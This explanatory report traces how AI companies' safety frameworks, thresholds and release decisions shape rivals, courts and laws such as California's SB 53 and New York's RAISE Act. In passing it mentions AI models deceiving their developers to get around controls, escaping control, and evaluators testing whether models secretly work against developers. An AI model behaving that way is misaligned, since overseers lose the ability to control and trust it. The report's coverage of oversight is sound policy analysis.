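# How AI companies' safety decisions become reference points for regulators, courts and other companies

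## What does it mean for a company's safety decision to become a reference point?

A company's safety decision becomes a reference point when outsiders use it as a benchmark, a template for rules or a piece of evidence, though they have no duty to follow it. The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), decide for themselves which abilities make a model dangerous, what protection such a model needs and when the public may use it. Rivals borrow these decisions, legislators draft from them, and lawyers quote them in court.

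### Frameworks, thresholds, safeguards and system cards

Most of these decisions start from a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable ("frontier") models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

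*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of a framework as an "if-then" relationship. If a measured sign of risk reaches a set level, the company must have protection of matching strength in place, and if it cannot provide that protection, it should pause. The "if" is usually a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards are required. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model, such as access limits, monitoring or security controls.

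Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, contains a typical threshold. It covers AI systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these systems, Anthropic plans to maintain protections that include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), exemptions for trusted users only, payments to outsiders who find ways around the screening, and security controls. The policy also lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

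OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to the definition METR quotes, each is the minimal set of abilities a model must have to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path.

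A rating has practical consequences. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026 and rated it "Critical" in cybersecurity. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated "High".

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement as well as measurement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European rules, describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. It adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded in the same announcement that ruling the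 threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Regulators, courts and other companies that rely on such a finding are therefore also relying on the company's judgement.

A company usually publishes the finding in a system card, a report released with the model that gives test results and the risk level the company assigned. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these go further than system cards because they assess overall risk and give the company's reasons for going ahead with development and release.

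Companies also revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, and its threshold for automated research has changed more than once. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A regulator or plaintiff who cites a framework therefore has to specify which version was in force on the date in question.

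### Who takes the decision

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the published rules give most release decisions to management, and the board reviews them, although people commonly call a release the company's decision, which suggests a board vote.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision on whether to release a model and accepts whatever risk remains. The Preparedness Framework calls this decision-maker "OpenAI Leadership". The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. It may also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's wording.

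The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above management. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee seems to have used that power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had delayed model releases. He was testifying in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The group calls this limited evidence that the oversight works, and management still makes the ordinary decisions.

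The arrangement may be changing. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The summary is weak evidence for such a significant claim. The Safety Advisory Group was still in place on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety determinations that "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. Because of the word "may", it is unclear how many determinations are reviewed with the group.

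Anthropic's rules are similar but more detailed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development and release plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, meaning the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

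The two companies differ more over who can change their safety policies. Anthropic's board approves every change to its policy, in consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the same process as releases. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides, but the board can step in.

It is less clear who approves releases at Google DeepMind. METR found some accountability arrangement in all twelve frameworks, including Google DeepMind's. But Stelling and colleagues, who scored the same companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, concluded that in general it is not clear who holds the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic documented in detail a role close to a dedicated executive risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a similar role, and the other eight companies,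 including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, got no credit on this point. These findings don't support assuming that directors approve Google DeepMind's releases.

The difference matters to outsiders. A threshold that a board adopted after debate is some evidence of the company's considered position, but a finding that a particular model falls below it may be the view of two executives working to a launch date, based on evidence their own staff gathered.

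### Precedent and reference point

In everyday speech, a company that holds back a model "sets a precedent". The legal term is narrower and refers to a court's ruling on a point of law that later courts, or at least lower courts in the same system, must follow. A judge who dislikes a binding precedent must still apply it or explain why the case at hand is different.

No decision by OpenAI or Anthropic has legal force of its own. A judge, legislator or competitor who reads Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons may find it sensible but is free to ignore it. The threshold has persuasive weight because the company knows its own models and there are few other worked-out answers. Stelling and colleagues use nearly the same term when they observe that legislation treats frameworks "as a source and point of reference". A company's rule acquires legal force only through a statute, a contract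 or a court.

### One rule, four uses

A hypothetical case shows how a company's safety decision can become a reference point. Company A publishes a framework that says that if a model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, the company will not release it without checking every customer's identity. Company B builds similar models but has not published a framework.

B may copy the rule. Its managers read A's framework, find that customers have started to ask about T, and add T to their own policy. Companies sometimes borrow openly, as when OpenAI acknowledges in its Preparedness Framework that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. But B can adopt T without S, or with a cheaper safeguard, and can drop the rule at any time. Laxer practices can spread too. OpenAI reserves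 the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

A legislature may adopt the rule in two ways. It can write T and S into a statute, in which case B must check identities even though it never agreed to, and A cannot escape the requirement by editing its framework. Or it can require each large developer to publish its own thresholds and comply with them, which is roughly the approach of SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A is then bound by S because it put S in its framework, while B may publish something weaker and be bound only by that.

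A's rule can also be treated as a promise that A must keep. If A releases a model that its own tests put above T and skips the identity checks, a state attorney general might allege that A misled the public, or might seek a penalty under a statute that requires companies to follow their own frameworks. The case would depend on what A said and did, including whether the model was above T and whether S was in place. It would matter little whether T was a wise place to draw the line. B faces no such claim because it made no promise. That is an awkward result, since B may have been more careless than A.

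Real frameworks are seldom as precise as T and S. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves far more room for argument than an identity check does. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%, and criticized phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" at the points that matter most, including pauses in development. They argue that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept commitments this vague. Their scores are based on documents rather than on what companies do, involve subjective judgement, and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, but the vague wording still makes the commitments hard to enforce.

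Finally, A's rule may serve as evidence, even against a company that never adopted it. If a criminal used B's model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital might sue B for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. Its lawyers could offer A's framework to show that people in the industry knew of the danger and that identity checks were feasible. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point outside the courtroom: when one company commits to a measure, that counts against other companies' claims that the measure is impractical. B could answer that A was unusually cautious, or that A sells a different product to different customers. The judge or jury would weigh these arguments, and A's rule would not settle the case. If the hospital sued A instead, the framework and the system card together would be evidence of what A itself knew on the day of release, which would be more damaging.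 The hospital's reading of those documents would still be an allegation until a court ruled on it, and a settlement would end the case without such a ruling.

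## How do one company's thresholds and release decisions spread to other companies?

AI companies began by borrowing the safety framework itself from one another. Anthropic calls its September 2023 policy the first of its kind. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google followed in May 2024, as Albergotti reported in *Inside Google DeepMind’s effort to understand its own creations* (2024).

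At the Seoul summit the same month, companies including Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada promised to publish frameworks, so the idea had spread well beyond the three best-known laboratories. The promise was voluntary, however, and many signatories were slow to keep it. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on a user's device.

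By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. The institute links the timing to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union. By then, companies were responding to regulators as well as to each other.

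### What the frameworks have in common

METR compared the twelve frameworks element by element in December 2025. All twelve companies promise some deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Fewer set conditions that could stop a project.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards, accountability, updates | 12 | none |
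| Protection of model weights (the trained model's files) against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timetable for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

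The companies' wording is most similar on biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold at the time covered help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's "High" level covers help for novices with basic relevant training, and G42's threshold covers help for someone with only introductory biology experience. But the companies measure "help" against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind considers how much more harm it would expect than in a world without generative AI. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and rate them differently.

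The frameworks also cover different risks. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's omits. Meta's covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, so it has little in common with Anthropic's framework of the same name.

Similar wording doesn't prove that one company copied another. METR has written sample frameworks and offers to help companies with their own, according to METR's *Published company policies*, so some of the resemblance may come from this shared adviser. OpenAI has acknowledged drawing on Anthropic's and Meta's work, which is better evidence, but the acknowledgement covers only a few features.

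Recruiting is one way that practices spread, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few had done so, other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes had the same effect. Amodei has an interest in this account, and the quoted passage gives no example of a practice or of a company that adopted one. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits value.

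Companies have not adopted many of each other's best practices. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median. The practices companies do copy may also be provisional. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares these commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version released to learn from its faults. He defends this approach because mature risk management could take decades to develop, and he suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. A company that copies an early version therefore adopts a rule its author expects to change. Anthropic, for example, replaced the policy in METR's comparison only two months later.

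### Restricting access to models that can hack

Companies can also copy each other's release decisions, but this is harder to trace because companies seldom publish all their reasons. In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as far ahead of others in cybersecurity. In September OpenAI limited the strongest hacking features of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

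The order of events is consistent with OpenAI imitating Anthropic, but OpenAI's 2025 framework already required safeguards for models with dangerous cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI would therefore have needed safeguards for a model like Astra even if Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview. The framework leaves the choice of safeguard open, so OpenAI could have given everyone the same features and relied on monitoring and refusals. If OpenAI took anything from Anthropic, it was most likely the decision to reserve the strongest features for a few approved users.

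Anthropic may also have influenced OpenAI by showing how serious the danger was. Amodei argued in June 2026 that Mythos Preview had revealed real cybersecurity risks, including possible disruption of finance and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's managers could have tightened their own plans because of that evidence, regardless of how Anthropic had released its model.

Both companies were under government pressure as well. In May 2026, while governments, banks and utilities were worried about Mythos, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* adds that CAISI had renegotiated similar 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers often give CAISI's testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so officials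 can see what a model could do if misused. Companies facing the same tests and officials might independently choose similar restrictions.

OpenAI's internal records could help to show whether it imitated Anthropic. A plan from before spring 2026 to restrict a model like Astra would count against imitation, while a Safety Advisory Group paper recommending Anthropic's access terms would count strongly for it. So would close similarities in details that the risk does not determine, such as which kinds of customer qualify first. If another developer restricted a model with only modest hacking skills, imitation might explain the decision, since the danger would not.

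On the public evidence, the shared risk better explains why OpenAI restricted Astra than Anthropic's example does, though that example may have shaped how OpenAI restricted it. OpenAI took the same approach in November with GPT-6 Cyber. A third company that wants to restrict a model can now cite both of its largest rivals, and a company that releases a comparable model to everyone will have to explain why.

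### Lowering safeguards to match a rival

A company can also use a rival's conduct to justify doing less. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI first applied to its o3 model in 2025, includes a clause on responding to a rival's weaker safeguards. Anthropic's marginal-risk argument can have a similar effect because it also measures a model's danger against what competitors have already released.

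Meta reached a similar position through its definitions. In the version METR compared, a threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already makes the scenario possible, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it.

Together, these rules could lower protection across several companies without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose OpenAI checks the identity of everyone who uses a model's strongest hacking features, and a rival releases an equally capable model with no checks. Criminals can use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that relaxing its own checks adds little risk. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic could then point to two weakly protected models when assessing how much risk its own model adds. OpenAI's conditions limit how far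 it can relax its checks, but they do not stop one careless release from weakening protection at other companies.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

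Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections. The least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Version 3.0 instead relies on regular Risk Reports and a list of safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs. Supporters saw these as a way to develop outside auditing and make the case for legislation, which could bind every company.

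The problem with this reasoning is that the new condition releases Anthropic from pausing in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse a change it made in version 3.0. thezvi objects to the wider strategy of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic competes at the frontier to draw rivals towards better practices. He argues that this also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI, and that the practices Anthropic holds up as an example are still inadequate.

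The case for version 3.0 also depends on the quality of the Risk Reports, and outside reviewers have found weaknesses in them. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated AI research. Anthropic had cited a staff survey on the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting reliable answers to such surveys.

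METR found another problem in November, after reviewing about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. That is one researcher's interpretation, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings that would help others check it.

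These reviews weaken the claim that reporting can replace a firm promise to stop. They also show that reporting can expose problems, since METR could find the understatement only because Anthropic let it see the internal data. Before version 3.0, METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development. A new count would show how many of those conditions remain. A drop would not by itself show that other companies had followed Anthropic in weakening their commitments, because they all face the competition that Anthropic cited and might have weakened them for that reason.

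### The embedded-evaluator pledge

In September 2026, Anthropic made a new promise and OpenAI matched it almost immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express), the evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models.

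Anthropic said it would give evaluators employee-like access whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman called this a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He made the pledge on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared. The evidence of influence is much stronger here than with Astra, because Altman was publicly answering Amodei and used nearly the same words.

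Evaluators quickly tried to define what the promise should mean. On 18 September, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which also cites statements by Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control over their findings and no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also asked companies to bring in several organisations and let them say publicly what access they had.

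Most companies signed a looser commitment later that month. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA agreed at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could meet that commitment without giving anyone employee-like access.

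Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material.

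Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers Anthropic plans. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August Risk Report. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

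Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that work on METR's November findings on acceleration had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up, but accepted that redacting them made METR's work harder to check. Embedded evaluators will face the same conflict, because the evidence that best explains a risk may also be a trade secret.

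OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can use unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Their assignments are narrower than the pledge suggested. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes them in detail:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
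- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

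Apollo's publication terms show how much independence the assessors have. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

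Critics say this is far from employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list, even one who approaches Apollo first. thezvi makes what may be the more serious objection, that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a task Amodei had put at the centre of the proposal.

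Three former OpenAI safety researchers also saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during the week he left. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired all three. They may therefore have a grievance as well as inside knowledge, but the published terms support their main complaint.

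ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House agreement in its announcement. The four assessments may well be enough to meet that commitment, but they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It plans a second assessment with Transluce in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

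## How do company frameworks become law?

California gave company frameworks legal force with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to write the kind of framework that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published, and to follow it. It lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves developers to set their own capability thresholds and safeguards.

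In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks "as an industry best practice" (AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It added that a mandate was necessary because some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, need a framework. Smaller ones must report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses.

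SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The single-incident requirement narrows the law considerably. If a chatbot harms a thousand people in a thousand separate conversations, the definition doesn't cover that harm, and a company may leave it out of its framework.

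The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices
- setting capability thresholds and testing models against them
- applying safeguards on the basis of the results
- reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
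- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

SB 53 requires developers to describe each item but does not fix what the description must contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by disclosing that it used none. The list also omits conditions for halting development or deployment, which most of the frameworks METR compared included.

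A large developer must implement and comply with the framework it has published, and review it at least once a year. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. Because the company can publish after making the change, the public may learn of a weaker rule only after staff have started applying it.

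Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include these in a system card. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on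 another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
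- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A thief could therefore copy a model's weights without creating a reportable incident, provided nobody was hurt.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. The company may not retaliate if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Late amendments removed this protection for contractors, although outside testers may be the first to see a problem.

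Under SB 53, a large developer is liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to AGORA's text of section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Summaries of the law disagree about the maximum, possibly because an earlier draft allowed $10 million.

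The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller ones have duties but face no fine for breaching them. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. But the law does not define how to count violations, so a company that released several models without a promised safeguard might face several penalties.

### Which provisions came from the companies

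The law's clearest borrowing from companies is the framework itself, with its capability thresholds and matching safeguards. The transparency report also builds on company practice. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers typically disclosed such information in model cards (documents like system cards), but the detail varied so much that some models could falsely seem safer than others.

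Anthropic told the committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It cited its Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards, and said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. Anthropic had a commercial interest in holding rivals to rules it already met. It also argued that, without a law, competition could give companies more and more reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

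Other provisions came from a working group that Newsom set up in 2024, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its report recommended incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The report compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, because both know more about their products' dangers than anyone else.

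The working group also noticed that many existing whistleblower protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. SB 53 makes such a breach unlawful, so an employee who reports one is reporting illegal conduct.

California had first considered a much stricter law. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and required them to be able to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors. A new state board would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. SB 53 originally kept some of this approach. It would have required audits from 2030 and let the attorney general update which developers the law covered, but legislators removed both provisions shortly before the final votes to address opponents' concerns.

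The final version therefore kept the provisions closest to company practice and dropped several that would have given outsiders more power. The remaining provisions were probably easier to pass because companies could hardly call their own practices unworkable. Lobbying also mattered. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected to the final penalties and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also warned, as the working group had, that the revenue test would miss small developers of dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

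### Keeping a promise and meeting a minimum

A law that only holds companies to their own frameworks lets them decide how much to promise. A law can instead set minimum content for frameworks, so that a company whose framework is too weak breaks the law even if it follows that framework fully. California, New York and Illinois mostly enforce companies' own promises, while the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice specifies more of the content.

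| Law or code | Required content of the framework | Outside checking | Maximum penalty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The company's approach to ten topics | No required audit | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same ten topics, "in detail" | A new state office, but no required audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | In force from January 2027 |
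| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same ten topics | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Set processes, named risks and measurable risk levels | The EU's AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Published July 2025; enforcement of the AI Act's rules from August 2026 |

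New York's RAISE Act moved towards California's design as it advanced. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act on 19 December 2025, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text omits the prohibition. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

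New York's final law repeats California's finding on industry best practice almost word for word. Both states require companies' frameworks to cover the same topics, but New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* is therefore only partly right to describe the required frameworks as identical. The "in detail" requirement could help New York's attorney general challenge a vague framework.

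New York also has stricter reporting rules. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and help fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could therefore make companies disclose more without new legislation, although the law gives it no express power to set a required level of safety.

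Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as modelled substantially on those of California and New York. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the law's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party.

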